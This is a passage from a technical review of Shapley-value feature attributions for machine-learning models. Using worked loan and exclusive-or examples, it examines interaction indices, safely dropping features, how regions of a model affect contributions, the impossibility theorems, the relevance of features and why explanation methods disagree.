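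*Beyond Additivity* (She, 2025) draws the same distinction between SHAP, which combines local values, and SAGE, which defines a payoff for the whole model and then divides it. It also argues that coalition values often aren't additive, and proposes learning an increasing transformation that makes them so. This could help when one strong feature makes the others redundant. It can't help with exclusive-or, where each input alone is worth 0 but the pair is not, because the transformation has to leave 0 at 0 and the two inputs' values still sum to 0.

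When features are dependent, each term is still divided equally among its features, but the terms themselves change. *PDD-SHAP* (2022) proves that this equal division holds however the model is written as a sum of such terms, including when the sum is built from partial dependence. In game theory, the terms that a value function produces are called Harsanyi dividends, and they exist whether or not the features are independent. A footnote in *Statistical Aspects of SHAP* acknowledges that earlier versions of the paper did not clearly distinguish these dividends from functional ANOVA, which in that paper assumes independent features.

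A more general form of functional ANOVA, from 2007, also allows dependent features. *Exact Functional ANOVA Decomposition for Categorical Inputs Models* (2026) and *Generalized Functional ANOVA* (2026) divide its terms equally to get another kind of contribution, which agrees with SHAP if the features are independent. This adds another value function to choose from but doesn't settle which one a reader should use.

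### Reporting interactions separately

An explanation can also list interactions, which a single number per feature can hide. In a scatter plot of SHAP contributions against a feature's value, the dots usually scatter vertically around a curve. In *From Shapley Values to Generalized Additive Models and back*, Bordt and von Luxburg (2022) attribute this spread to interactions that the Shapley value includes in single-feature contributions. For a model without interactions, the marginal contributions fall exactly on a curve, even if the features are strongly dependent.

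They propose n-Shapley Values, which give contributions to all groups of up to n features. With n = 1, these are the ordinary Shapley values. With n equal to the number of features, they are the full set of terms. The values in between use the Shapley interaction index, which game theorists introduced in 1999. For a pair of features, it averages

v(T ∪ {i, j}) − v(T ∪ {i}) − v(T ∪ {j}) + v(T)

over all coalitions T without i and j, using weights similar to those of the Shapley value. With n = 2, each pair gets its index, Iᵢⱼ, and each feature gives up half of the index of every pair it belongs to:

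φᵢ⁽²⁾ = φᵢ − ½ Σ Iᵢⱼ, summed over all other features j

For exclusive-or with a prediction of 1, the pair's index is 1/2. Subtracting half of this from each input's contribution of 1/4 leaves 0, and the pair gets the entire 1/2. This describes the model much better than giving each input 1/4.

But stopping at too small a group can be misleading. In the earlier three-way exclusive-or, only the three attributes together have any effect, yet each has a Shapley value of 1/6. With n = 2, each attribute's value changes sign, to −1/12, and each pair gets 1/4. The values for single attributes and pairs become 0 only at n = 3, where the group of three gets the whole 1/2.

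Other interaction indices handle the remainder differently. The Shapley Taylor index gives 0 to each attribute and 1/6 to each pair in the same example. According to Bordt and von Luxburg, this index and a third, Faith-Shap, also recover a model's terms correctly if the chosen group size n is large enough. An analyst who doesn't know how large the interactions are can increase n until the explanation stops changing.

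Combining instance-level explanations into a model-level one can require contributions for groups of features as well as single features. Bordt and von Luxburg found that a random forest predicting income relied on interactions among many features. For a nearest-neighbour classifier on the same task, the scattered contributions for age became a clean curve as they raised n, the largest group size allowed, from 1 to 10. But ten features form 1,023 groups. Even single features and pairs give 55 numbers, which is a lot for a loan applicant who wants to know why the bank refused her.

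Selected pairs of features can still be very informative. Muschalik and colleagues explain a house price prediction for a location in San Francisco. The Shapley values for longitude and latitude both show a contribution, but the interaction values show that most of latitude's contribution comes from its interaction with longitude. The exact location therefore matters, not how far north it is.

*Do Not Trust Additive Explanations* makes a similar argument with a two-year-old boy in second class on the Titanic. A random forest gave him a 96% chance of survival. When features are added in the order sex, class, age, his age raises the prediction by 81 percentage points and his class lowers it by 7. When age is added before class, age raises it by 27 points and class raises it by 48. SHAP averages over all orders and attributes 41 points to age, which doesn't show how much the effect of his age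 depends on his class.

The paper suggests two remedies. One is to draw a bar around each contribution showing how much it varies across orders. In the two-input exclusive-or, the contribution of +1/4 would have a bar from 0 to +1/2. The other is iBreakDown, which ranks single features and pairs by the size of their effects and includes a pair in the explanation as one item if its interaction is large enough.

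To find out how often this matters, the paper applies iBreakDown to 28 data sets, with four models for each and 50 predictions per model. It reports that about 71% of the 5,600 explanations contained interactions, but the counts in its tables add up to 2,036, or 36%. For random forests alone, the figure is 51%. So interactions are common, but the paper's claim that they occur in most explanations doesn't hold for the experiment as a whole.

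Some of the detected interactions may also depend on the scale of the output. The simplest boosted models in the experiment used trees with a single split and could not represent interactions, yet 15% of their explanations contained some. This may be because such classifiers add up their trees on the log-odds scale, so their predicted probabilities aren't additive. The paper attributes the interactions to correlations in the data, but that is less likely. Its algorithm replaces values without regard to the other features, so correlations cannot create an interaction in an additive model.

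### Dropping features with small averages

Scientists often use mean absolute SHAP values to decide which features to discard. Bhattacharjee, Frohnapfel and von Luxburg (2025), in *How to safely discard features based on aggregate SHAP values*, show that this is unsafe when SHAP uses the marginal value function. For ring-shaped data, they construct a model in which one feature clearly affects the predictions but has a contribution of exactly 0 in every instance.

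A smaller example shows how this can happen. Suppose the data contain only four instances, (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1), all equally common, and the model is

f(x₁, x₂) = x₁ − 4x₁x₂²

On these instances the model simply predicts x₁. The average prediction is 0. To explain the prediction of 1 for (1, 0), we first hide x₂. Half of the background values of x₂ are 0, for which the model predicts 1, and the rest are 1 or −1, for which it predicts −3. This gives v({1}) = −1. If we hide x₁ instead, the predictions average out to v({2}) = 0. Therefore

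φ₁ = ½(−1 − 0) + ½(1 − 0) = 0

φ₂ = ½(0 − 0) + ½(1 − (−1)) = 1

The calculation for (−1, 0) is the same with the signs reversed, and all contributions are 0 for the other two instances. The mean absolute contribution is 0 for x₁ and 1/2 for x₂, so an analyst would discard x₁, even though it equals the prediction every time. Averaging more instances wouldn't help, because x₁ has a contribution of 0 in every explanation.

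The error comes from instances like (1, 1), which never occur but affect the calculation. Bhattacharjee and colleagues therefore propose including such instances in the average. The analyst shuffles each column of the data separately, then calculates the SHAP values for the shuffled instances. In the example, x₁ contributes −2 to the prediction for (1, 1), so its mean absolute contribution rises from 0 to 1/2.

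"How to safely discard features based on aggregate SHAP values" proves that if a feature's contribution is 0 for every combination of values that shuffling each feature's values independently can produce, the model's output doesn't depend on that feature for any of those combinations. If the average absolute contribution over these combinations is small, removing the feature has only a small effect. Both results also hold for contributions estimated with KernelSHAP, even if the estimates are inaccurate.

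The guarantee holds in only one direction, because a large average after shuffling may come entirely from combinations of feature values that never occur. The feature could still be redundant for real data. Shuffling is therefore a sensible check before discarding a feature, but the resulting ranking no longer describes the real population.

### What a ranking leaves out

Even a reliable ranking of mean absolute contributions doesn't tell a reader whether higher values of a feature raise or lower the prediction. Kim, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *φ-Table*, show with a simple model that importance and direction can come apart:

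f(x₁, x₂) = a(x₁² − E[X₁²]) + cx₂

The two features are independent, each with a mean of 0, and x₁ is distributed symmetrically around its mean. If a is large enough, x₁ has the higher mean absolute contribution. But x₁ raises the prediction equally at both ends of its range, so the best-fitting straight line through its effect is flat, while the effect of the less important feature, x₂, has a clear direction.

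Kim and colleagues propose a table that reports these properties side by side. They select the features with the highest mean absolute SHAP values, then fit a linear surrogate to the model's predictions using only those features. For each feature, the table gives its SHAP importance, its coefficient in the surrogate and a confidence interval for that coefficient. It also reports the surrogate's fidelity, measured as the share of variance in the predictions that it explains, and how much the coefficients change when the analyst resamples the instances.

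They tested this on random forests trained on seven data sets, with 20 repetitions each:

| Data set | Top features with a clear direction | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|
| Combined Cycle Power Plant | 100% | 0.98 |
| Air Quality | 81% | 0.96 |
| Energy Efficiency | 88% | 0.93 |
| California Housing | 88% | 0.80 |
| Airfoil Self-Noise | 100% | 0.64 |
| Concrete Compressive Strength | 98% | 0.61 |
| Bike Sharing | 64% | 0.40 |

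A feature has a clear direction here if the confidence interval for its coefficient excludes 0. For the power plant, a ranking with a plus or minus sign beside each feature would be a good summary. For bike sharing, more than a third of the top features had no clear direction, and the surrogate missed most of the variation in the predictions.

Fidelity doesn't show whether a surrogate's coefficients are stable. In a separate run, the California housing surrogate had a fidelity of 0.78, but resampling changed its coefficients by an average of 65% of their overall size. This can happen when features are strongly correlated. If f = x₁ + x₂, and x₁ and x₂ have a correlation of 0.99, a linear surrogate fits perfectly, but a small error in the data can cause an error a hundred times larger in the coefficients.

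These results support reporting more than a ranking, but the confidence intervals need careful interpretation. The intervals are computed with the trained model and selected features held fixed, so they don't show whether a retrained model would behave the same way. They also shrink as the analyst explains more instances, so even a tiny slope will eventually count as a clear direction. A related problem appears in the airfoil results, where every top feature has a clear sign but the surrogate misses more than a third of the variation.

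The table also uses one coefficient per feature, so it can't describe interactions. For exclusive-or, both coefficients would be 0, even though each input has a mean absolute contribution of 1/4. The fidelity would also be 0, so the reader would at least have a reason not to interpret the zero coefficients as a lack of influence.

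## What does a contribution reveal about the model's behaviour at that instance?

The model may not have used a feature for a given prediction even if that feature has a non-zero contribution. Raising a feature with a positive contribution may not raise the prediction, and a feature with a zero contribution may still have made a difference. All three are possible even when the contributions are exact and the features are independent, so that the marginal and conditional value functions agree.

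### A model that switches between inputs

Suppose a bank judges employees by their salaries and self-employed applicants by their business profits. Let x₁ be 1 for a high salary, x₂ be 1 for high profits, and x₃ be 1 for someone who is self-employed. The model is

f = x₁ if x₃ = 0, and f = x₂ if x₃ = 1

where an output of 1 means approval. The features are independent, and each is equally likely to be 0 or 1. One applicant is an employee with a high salary who also runs a profitable business on the side, so her instance is (1, 1, 0) and the bank approves her.

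| Known features | Expected output |
|---|---|
| none | 1/2 |
| salary | 3/4 |
| profits | 3/4 |
| employment status | 1/2 |
| salary and profits | 1 |
| salary and employment status | 1 |
| profits and employment status | 1/2 |
| all three | 1 |

The Shapley values are 3/8 for her salary, 1/8 for her profits and 0 for her employment status.

The model never reads an employee's profits, so the 1/8 doesn't mean that it used them for this applicant. The 1/8 is an average over the orders in which her features can be added. In half of them, her profits are added before her employment status, when she could still be self-employed, so high profits raise the expected output by 1/4. In the other half, her status is added first, and her profits then change nothing.

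Her employment status gets a contribution of 0, even though it determines which input the model uses. Learning that she is an employee raises the expected output by 1/4 if only her high salary is known, and lowers it by 1/4 if only her high profits are known. In the other cases it changes nothing, so the effects cancel. This zero is easier to defend than the 1/8 for her profits, because the bank would also have approved her if she had been self-employed. If her profits had been low, her status would have received +1/4.

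Both numbers are correct as shares of the gap of 1/2 between this prediction and the average, which is what the Shapley value divides. High profits do make approval more likely for someone whose employment status is unknown. That is enough for an analyst comparing the applicant with the average one. But a letter telling the applicant that the bank approved her partly because of her profits would be wrong, since her business could fail without affecting the decision.

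### How other regions of the model affect a contribution

Amoukou and Brunel prove a general version of this result for piecewise linear models, which divide the possible inputs into regions and use a different linear formula in each. Their theorem assumes independent features and box-shaped regions, whose sides are thresholds on single features. A decision tree with a linear formula in each leaf has such regions.

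The full expression for a contribution is long, but it becomes simple for a feature that doesn't help to define any region's boundary:

φᵢ = (xᵢ − E[Xᵢ]) · Σ qₖaᵢₖ, summed over all regions k

Here aᵢₖ is the feature's coefficient in region k. The weight qₖ is the probability that an input falls in region k when a coalition of the other features takes its values from the instance and the rest are drawn at random, averaged over coalitions with the Shapley weights. These weights qₖ add up to 1, so a contribution looks like that of an ordinary linear model, except that its coefficient is a weighted average over all the regions, including those that don't contain the instance.

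In the bank's model, the formula for employees has a weight of 3/4 and the formula for the self-employed a weight of 1/4. Her salary is 1/2 above its average, so it contributes 3/4 × 1/2 = 3/8. Her profits contribute 1/4 × 1/2 = 1/8.

The formula that the model used for this prediction can have a weight much lower than 3/4. If ten independent yes-or-no features define the region, and each is equally likely to take either value, that formula's weight is only about 18%. The other 82% goes to formulas that the model didn't use for this prediction. Contributions can therefore become less local as a model divides its inputs more finely.

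Amoukou and Brunel also say that Shapley values can give importance to a feature that is "globally irrelevant", by which they mean one that plays no part in defining the boundaries between regions. The applicant's profits meet this definition, although the model uses them for everyone who is self-employed. The claim is therefore compatible with the dummy axiom, under which a feature that never changes the value of any coalition gets 0. If the model never uses a feature, all its coefficients are 0, and so is its contribution under their formula. The theorem shows that a contribution can reflect how the model treats other people, but not that an unused feature can receive credit when features are independent.

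The conclusion has also been extended to neural networks with piecewise linear units. The regions of such networks usually have slanted sides, so the theorem as stated doesn't cover them. We should still expect contributions to mix the formulas of different regions, because hiding features moves the instance from one region to another.

### Explaining a region instead of an instance

Amoukou and Brunel's remedy, R-LOCO (Regional Leave Out COvariates), applies the model-level measure LOCO to groups of similar instances. It retrains a model without each feature in turn and records how much the prediction error increases for every instance. It then groups instances with similar increases across the features and averages each feature's increases within each group. A new instance gets the scores of the group whose members are closest to it.

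If R-LOCO puts all employees in the bank example in one group, and the outcome always equals the model's output, then with squared error salary scores 1/4, profits 0 and employment status 1/8. Status has a positive score because some employees have a high salary and low profits, or the reverse, so their prediction depends on which of the two the model uses. These scores match the formula the model applies to employees much better than the Shapley values do. However, they measure lost accuracy, so they don't show whether a feature raises or lowers the prediction, and they don't add up to it.

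Amoukou and Brunel prove that if a group lies entirely within one region, its scores for features that don't define boundaries depend only on that region's formula. Employment status does define a boundary, so its score also depends on the formula for the self-employed. It should, because either formula could apply when the status is left out.

The method was tested on three artificial models in which one or two features determine which formula applies. The score for each instance is the number of features in the applicable formula that were among the method's top-ranked features, leaving out the features that determine which formula applies. The table shows the average score over 50 runs.

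| Method | Linear formulas | Formulas with curved terms | Formulas with interactions |
|---|---|---|---|
| R-LOCO | 97% | 86% | 67% |
| R-LOCO, given the true regions | 100% | 100% | 94% |
| LOCO | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| LIME | 53% | 43% | 44% |
| Shapley values | 41% | 30% | 44% |

The 41% for Shapley values is difficult to reconcile with the theorem. The first model is x₁ + x₂ if x₆ ≤ 0 and x₃ + x₄ otherwise, with all features uniform between −1 and 1. As in the bank example, the two active features (those in the sum that applies) get 3/4 of their values, and the two inactive ones get 1/4. An inactive feature can outrank an active one only if its value is more than three times as large. With exact Shapley values, about 80% of the top two features would therefore be correct on average, compared with half if two of the four were picked at random. The 41% is more likely to come from how the experiment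 estimated or ranked the values than from the definition of the Shapley value. R-LOCO still does better than 80% on this model, but its real advantage is probably much smaller than the table suggests.

R-LOCO also depends on finding the right groups. It can't find them in an example from Amoukou and Brunel, where the model predicts x₂ when x₁ is at least 0 and −x₂ otherwise. Leaving out either feature causes the same squared error in both regions, so the lists of losses don't distinguish them. Amoukou and Brunel suggest adding signed changes in the prediction to the lists, which separates the regions in this case.

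R-LOCO was tested on two real data sets, about diabetes and Californian house prices, by replacing the top-ranked features with zeros and measuring how much accuracy a boosted tree model lost. R-LOCO did best on the diabetes data. On the housing data it was best for the top three features, but another regional method was slightly better after that. This test suits R-LOCO, which itself ranks features by lost accuracy, and is weaker evidence of whether Shapley values divide a prediction correctly.

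### Does a positive contribution mean that more is better?

This reading fails even for a linear model. In the earlier example f = 2x₁ − 3x₂ + 4, the value x₂ = −1 contributes +3, but raising x₂ lowers the prediction. The contribution is positive because x₂ is below its average of 0 and its coefficient is negative. A reader who knows that the model is linear can work out the direction from the contribution's sign and whether the value is above or below average. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that no such rule is reliable for more flexible models.

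Their result applies to any method that satisfies completeness and linearity. Completeness is another name for the efficiency axiom. Linearity, in their sense, means that if a model is a sum of single-feature terms, each feature gets the contribution it would get if its own term were the whole model. Marginal Shapley values and integrated gradients have both properties. Conditional Shapley values don't satisfy this kind of linearity if the features are dependent, because they can be nonzero for a feature that has no term in the model.

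The proof also requires a sufficiently rich class of models. Whatever the model does near the instance, the class must contain models that do the same there but have simple piecewise linear shapes further away. Neural networks of moderate size meet this condition, but linear models don't. The proof also requires some of the background data to lie outside the neighbourhood in question.

A model with one feature shows why the result holds. Suppose a bank's model uses only income, its average prediction is 0.80, and it predicts 0.90 for a particular applicant. By completeness, her income contributes the whole difference, +0.10. The contribution would be the same whether the prediction rises, falls or stays level around her income, as long as the average remains 0.80. It therefore doesn't show whether earning slightly more would help her.

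Conversely, her contribution can change even if the model's predictions at and near her income stay the same. If the bank changes only its predictions for much richer applicants and the average rises to 0.95, her contribution drops to −0.05.

The theorem covers every rule for inferring a model's behaviour from contributions. Suppose a rule is used to tell whether a model rises or falls near the instance. It has a lowest probability of being right on any rising model, and a lowest probability of being right on any falling model. The theorem limits the sum of these two probabilities to 1, which a coin toss also achieves, with a half for each. A rule that recognises every rising model must therefore fail on at least one falling model.

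This guarantee concerns the worst cases, and a typical model could be easier to interpret. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore consider the models f = axⁿ − x with a random coefficient a. They state that at x = 1 the contribution and the slope have opposite signs for between a quarter and a half of these models. We can check this for n = 2, with background values that average 0 and have a mean square of 0.75. The slope is positive if a is above 1/2, but the contribution is positive only if a is above 4. If a follows a standard normal distribution, the signs disagree about 31% of the time. The calculation relies on the background values averaging about 0, a condition missing from the stated result. If every background value were 0.8, the signs would disagree only about 2% of the time.

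### The tests on trained networks

To see what happens with models trained on real data, Bilodeau and colleagues used five tabular data sets (wine, credit approval, chess, bacterial proteins and abalone) and three sets of images. They trained ten neural networks on each and explained 20 instances per network. For each feature they asked two questions:

- Does raising the feature increase the output more than lowering it does?
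- Is the output unusually sensitive to the feature?

They found the true answers by making 20 copies of the instance, with the feature's values spread across 10% of its total range in either direction, and running the network on each. They then tried to predict these answers from the contributions at 40 thresholds. For both SHAP and integrated gradients, the curves of true against false positives were close to those of random guessing in almost all the experiments. Simpler methods that use only the instance's surroundings, including LIME and the plain gradient, sometimes did much better on the tabular data, but on images every method was close to guessing.

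The test of direction is harder on SHAP than it first appears, because the test treats a large positive contribution as evidence that raising the feature helps. In a linear model, this would be wrong for about half of the instances if values are equally likely to be above or below average. SHAP would therefore look like random guessing even on a linear model, where a better rule would always give the right answer. This probably also explains why integrated gradients did worse with a baseline of average values than with a baseline of minimum values. No feature can be below its minimum, so with the minimum baseline the sign of a contribution in a linear model always matches the direction of the effect.

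The results on direction are thus good evidence against reading the sign directly, but weaker evidence that contributions contain no information about direction. The sensitivity question is a fairer test because it uses only the contribution's size, so SHAP's poor results there are harder to dismiss.

### Asking the model directly

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding on a precise question, then querying the model to answer it. An analyst can test whether a feature matters near an instance by changing that feature at random many times and checking whether the output changes. If the output can't change faster than a known rate, the analyst can calculate how many queries are needed to detect a given effect with a given probability.

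In their example, ten pixels might contain a watermark, and the analyst wants to know whether changing them by up to 5% can change the output by more than 1%. Detecting this with over 90% probability takes roughly 20,000 queries, because a query has to come close to the right combination of all ten pixel values. By their formula, each pixel is close enough 40% of the time, so all ten are close enough only about once in 9,500 queries. For a single feature, five queries are enough.

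Querying the model directly can also take fewer predictions than computing contributions. In the experiments on tabular data, finding the true answer for one feature took 20 queries. The SHAP estimates used 100 background instances and up to 500 coalitions, so one explanation could take up to 50,000 predictions.

The guarantee doesn't extend to models whose output can jump, such as decision trees, because a jump can affect an arbitrarily narrow range of values. Changing one feature at a time may also produce instances that never occur. Even so, if an applicant wants to know whether paying off a debt would help, a new prediction with the lower debt is more useful than the sign of a contribution.

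The defence of the Shapley value is correct here too. The contribution of +0.10 in the one-feature example is exactly how far the applicant's income moved her prediction from the average, and it is not defined as a slope. But people use contributions to decide what to change. Bilodeau and colleagues cite studies that used SHAP or integrated gradients to choose which features to adjust to make a model's outcomes fairer. The defence answers criticism of the definition, but it doesn't support conclusions about what to change.

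### Features that settle the output

The feature that matters most can have a contribution of zero. Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2024) construct a model with two binary features and a nonzero parameter α in *SHAP scores fail pervasively even when Lipschitz succeeds*. The last column of the table shows a loan version of this model, with α set to 0.05 and 0.20 subtracted from every output. Feature 1 is whether the applicant has a guarantor, and feature 2 is whether she has a clean payment record.

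| Guarantor | Clean record | Output | Predicted repayment |
|---|---|---|---|
| no | no | 1 − 6α | 0.50 |
| no | yes | 1 + 2α | 0.90 |
| yes | no | 1 | 0.80 |
| yes | yes | 1 | 0.80 |

The instance to explain has both a guarantor and a clean record. With all four combinations equally likely, the expected outputs are

v(∅) = 1 − α, v({1}) = 1, v({2}) = 1 + α, v({1, 2}) = 1

and the contributions are

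φ₁ = ½[1 − (1 − α)] + ½[1 − (1 + α)] = 0

φ₂ = ½[(1 + α) − (1 − α)] + ½[1 − 1] = α

In the loan model, the guarantor therefore gets 0 and the clean record gets +0.05. Yet because the applicant has a guarantor, the model predicts 0.80 whatever the payment record. Losing the guarantor would raise the prediction to 0.90. By increasing α, we can make the clean record's contribution as large as we like, even though the record still has no effect on this prediction.

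Létoffé and colleagues use a definition of relevance that captures this difference. A set of features is sufficient if fixing them at the instance's values keeps the output the same, whatever values the other features take. A sufficient set is minimal if removing any feature would lose this guarantee. A feature is relevant if it belongs to at least one minimal sufficient set, and irrelevant otherwise. In the example, the only minimal sufficient set contains just the guarantor, so the guarantor is relevant and the clean record is irrelevant.

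Researchers in this field call a minimal sufficient set an abductive explanation. They also study contrastive explanations, which are minimal sets of features whose values can be changed to alter the output. A feature that appears in no abductive explanation appears in no contrastive explanation either, so an irrelevant feature is never needed to preserve the output or to change it.

For numerical predictions, which features are relevant can depend on how large a difference in the output we choose to count as a change. If the bank approves everyone with a prediction of at least 0.70, a clean record alone is also sufficient for approval. Both features are then relevant to the decision, although only the guarantor is relevant to the exact prediction.

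A feature can be relevant in this sense even if the model doesn't read it. For the employee with a high salary and a profitable business, one minimal sufficient set is her salary and employment status. Another is her salary and profits, because two high values guarantee approval whichever one the model reads. Her profits are therefore relevant, even though the model doesn't read them. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (Huang and Marques-Silva, 2023) uses a mirror image of this model as an example in which the feature that acts as the switch is relevant but has a contribution of 0.

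If her salary is low instead, the bank refuses her, and the only minimal sufficient set is her salary and employment status. The model now doesn't read her profits, and they are irrelevant to the decision, but they still contribute +1/8.

### How common are these cases?

Examples with only a few output values might seem artificial, so Létoffé and colleagues also construct models with continuous inputs and outputs. One of them is Lipschitz continuous, so there is a limit to how fast its output can change. Researchers often train models this way so that tiny changes in the input can't cause large changes in the prediction. In this model, the relevant feature again has a contribution of 0 and the irrelevant one has a contribution of α. They also sketch how to make the model as smooth as desired while keeping these contributions, so smoothness alone doesn't solve the problem.

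The evidence about how often such problems occur is weaker. In *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023), Huang and Marques-Silva search exhaustively through small logical functions and call the problems "not at all uncommon". In the later "Refutation", they prove that some of these problems occur for functions of any size from three or four features upward, and give lower limits for how many functions are affected. With four features, an irrelevant feature has a non-zero contribution in at least about 250 of the 65,536 possible functions, or 0.4%. The guaranteed share shrinks rapidly as features are added. They acknowledge that these limits are loose, so the true numbers could be much higher. But counting across all possible functions would not show how often the problem occurs in models that people train.

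Irrelevant features with non-zero contributions are easy to find. For the instance "1 OR 0", the 1 alone makes the output 1, so the 0 is irrelevant, but IME gives the 0 a contribution of −1/8 because it is evidence against an output of 1.

The definition of relevance excludes such evidence against the outcome. Suppose a bank's model uses only yes-or-no features, and a "yes" never makes approval less likely. If the bank refuses an applicant, none of her "yes" answers can belong to a minimal sufficient set for the refusal, because fixing them does nothing to rule out approval. Her "yes" for good income would therefore be irrelevant. She may still want to know that it counted in her favour, which a positive contribution would show.

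The same explanation applies to a case in "A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability". The output is 1 if x₄ is 1 and exactly two of the other three features are 1, so it is 0 for the instance (1, 1, 1, 1). The irrelevant feature x₄ has the largest contribution, +0.17, while the other three get −0.12 each. The output can be 1 only if x₄ is 1, so learning that x₄ is 1 doubles the probability of that output until the other three values are all known and rule it out. The contribution is reasonable as a description of evidence, but misleading if a reader takes the largest number to be the main reason for the output of 0.

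Relevant features with a contribution of 0 are a more serious problem, because a reader of the explanation would overlook them. An exact zero requires a precise balance. If we change the first output in the example from 1 − 6α to 1 − 5α, the relevant feature gets −α/8 instead of 0, but the irrelevant feature gets 7α/8, which is still seven times as large in magnitude. Exact zeros may be rare in trained models, but a decisive feature can get a small contribution without such a precise balance.

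### Repairing the scores

*Towards trustable SHAP scores* (2024) keeps the Shapley formula but changes the value function. The new functions depend on whether the output stays similar to the original prediction, not on the expected output. One such function sets v(S) to 1 if the features in S are sufficient for the prediction and to 0 otherwise. The Shapley value then becomes the Shapley–Shubik index, which political scientists use to measure voting power. The features are the voters, and the sufficient sets are the winning coalitions. *From SHAP Scores to Feature Importance Scores* (2024) also relates minimal sufficient sets to such power indices.

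This value function gives the guarantor a score of 1 and the clean record a score of 0, in line with their relevance. For the approved employee with high profits, the scores are 2/3 for her salary and 1/6 each for her profits and employment status. Her employment status, the switch, now gets credit, but so do her profits, which the model didn't read. The repair therefore corrects the scores as a measure of which facts guarantee the output, but not as a measure of which inputs the model read.

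The details of the new value function also matter. If v(S) is instead the probability that the output stays the same, the guarantor gets 1/2 and the clean record gets 0, which also matches their relevance. But for a yes-or-no model that predicts 1, this probability equals the expected output, so the scores are the same as the original Shapley values and the employee's status would still get 0.

Sufficiency is also hard to establish because it must hold for every possible value of the remaining features, which no sample of queries can prove for a large black box. Exact Shapley values are quick to compute for one class of logic circuits, but Huang and Marques-Silva argue that scores respecting relevance are unlikely to be, even for those circuits. Their alternative score requires listing all the minimal sufficient sets, which they expect to be difficult for complex models.

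### When a zero is taken to mean no effect

The guarantor's score of 0 can again be defended as a correct division of the gap, since it averages two effects: a guarantor raises the expected prediction by 0.05 if nothing else is known and lowers it by 0.05 if the clean record is known. However, Štrumbelj and Kononenko, who developed the method, encouraged a broader reading. Huang and Marques-Silva quote their statement that a feature with no influence on the prediction gets a contribution of 0. Readers can easily reverse this and wrongly conclude that a contribution of 0 means no influence.

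A 2021 study in *Nature*, cited by Bilodeau and colleagues, drew this conclusion about the eligibility rules for cancer trials. It used Shapley values to examine the rules and concluded that those with values near zero had made no difference to the hazard ratio, a measure of patients' survival. The guarantor example refutes this reading. A rule that improves the ratio in some combinations of rules and worsens it in others could also have a value near zero. The study's conclusion may still be right, but the Shapley values alone can't support it.

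IME's sampling can help tell the two kinds of zero apart without extra computation. If the model never uses a feature, every sampled difference for that feature is exactly 0. For the guarantor, there are eight equally likely combinations of feature order and background instance. One gives a difference of +0.30, three give −0.10 and four give 0. The average is 0, but the nonzero differences show that the guarantor affects the model's predictions. Software that reports only the average omits this information.

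## Why do explanations of the same prediction disagree?

An analyst who explains one refused loan with both LIME and SHAP may get two lists that rank different features first, or that disagree about whether the applicant's income helped her. The methods may measure different things. The lists could also differ because of the background data or the random numbers the software drew. If the bank retrained its model between the two runs, the lists may describe different models.

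### Different methods on the same model

Krishna, Han and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists for *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022). Of these, 22 almost always ran several explanation methods on the same prediction, and 21 had often found that the results conflicted. Nearly all thought the raw numbers from different methods were not comparable. They instead compared the top features, their order and their signs.

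Krishna and colleagues turned these concerns into six measures. To see how much the choice matters, suppose one explanation lists income (+), debts (−) and age (+), in that order, and another lists debts (−), income (+) and age (−).

| Measure | What it records | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Feature agreement | share of the top features that both lists contain | 1 |
| Rank agreement | share that both lists contain in the same position | 1/3 |
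| Sign agreement | share that both lists contain with the same sign | 2/3 |
| Signed rank agreement | share with the same position and sign | 0 |
| Rank correlation | similarity of the two orders, from −1 (reversed) to 1 (identical) | 1/2 |
| Pairwise rank agreement | share of feature pairs that both lists put in the same order | 2/3 |

They applied these measures to LIME, KernelSHAP and four gradient-based methods. One data set, COMPAS, contains seven features of criminal defendants and the risk category that a commercial program gave them. For a neural network trained on it, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods had a negative rank correlation for several defendants. For a network that sorted news sentences by topic, rank agreement on the top 11 words was mostly below 0.1. On photographs, LIME and KernelSHAP ranked the importance of patches similarly, with a rank correlation of 0.90. Two of the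 gradient-based methods, which score single pixels, had a correlation of 0.001.

Random sampling doesn't explain these results. With seven features, KernelSHAP could evaluate all 128 coalitions and return exact Shapley values, and Krishna and colleagues increased the number of samples for the other methods until their explanations stopped changing.

The gradient methods agreed strongly within two pairs but disagreed across them, which suggests a better reason for the disagreement. One pair was the plain gradient and SmoothGrad, which averages the gradient over noisy copies of the instance. The other was integrated gradients and gradient × input, which multiplies each gradient by the feature's value.

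The same split appears in the earlier linear model f = 2x₁ − 3x₂ + 4. For the instance x₁ = 1/2, x₂ = −1/10, the gradient and SmoothGrad both give 2 and −3, so x₂ ranks first, with a negative sign. Gradient × input, integrated gradients with a baseline of zeros, and SHAP with feature averages of 0 all give +1 and +0.3, so x₁ ranks first and both signs are positive. All of these numbers are correct. The gradient and SmoothGrad measure how fast the prediction changes with each feature, while the other methods measure how far each feature has moved the prediction from a reference point.

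Much of the disagreement between methods would remain even if every method worked perfectly. Errors may well add to it. Krishna and colleagues suggest that methods may disagree more on complex models because each gives an explanation that is false in a different way.

*GRANITE* (2026) therefore defines disagreement more narrowly, comparing only explanations that measure the same type of influence on the same behaviour. It attributes any remaining disagreement to how the methods fill in hidden features or handle interactions, then looks for regions of the data in which the explanations agree. In the two-input exclusive-or, for example, EXPLAIN gives x₁ a contribution of +1/2 to a prediction of 1, while IME gives it +1/4. Among instances with x₂ = 1, no interaction remains and both methods give +1/2. However, the contribution then compares the prediction with the average for that region instead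 of the whole population.

Practitioners had no such procedure. Krishna and colleagues showed 25 people from universities and companies pairs of conflicting explanations and asked which they would rely on. Participants chose KernelSHAP in 67% of the disagreements that involved it, and gradient × input in 7%. About a third of the reasons they gave concerned a method's theory or how recent it was, and another third concerned how well the explanation matched their intuition. Choosing by intuition is risky because one purpose of an explanation is to show when a model works in an unexpected way. An analyst who expected a newsgroup classifier to rely on religious vocabulary might have rejected the accurate explanation that pointed to the word "Posting".

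Krishna and colleagues report that, of the 14 participants who said they had met the problem at work, 12 (86%) either used arbitrary rules of thumb or did not know how to resolve a conflict. The other two proposed measuring how faithful each explanation was. With so few participants, these figures are only a rough guide to the profession. In the journal version, Krishna et al. (2024) conclude more cautiously that practitioners often use ad hoc heuristics.

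### Changing the settings or the background data

A single method can also give conflicting explanations when its settings change. In the earlier sickness example, both of LIME's coefficients change from negative to positive when the kernel width passes about 1.4. SHAP has no kernel width to set, but changing its background data can have the same effect.

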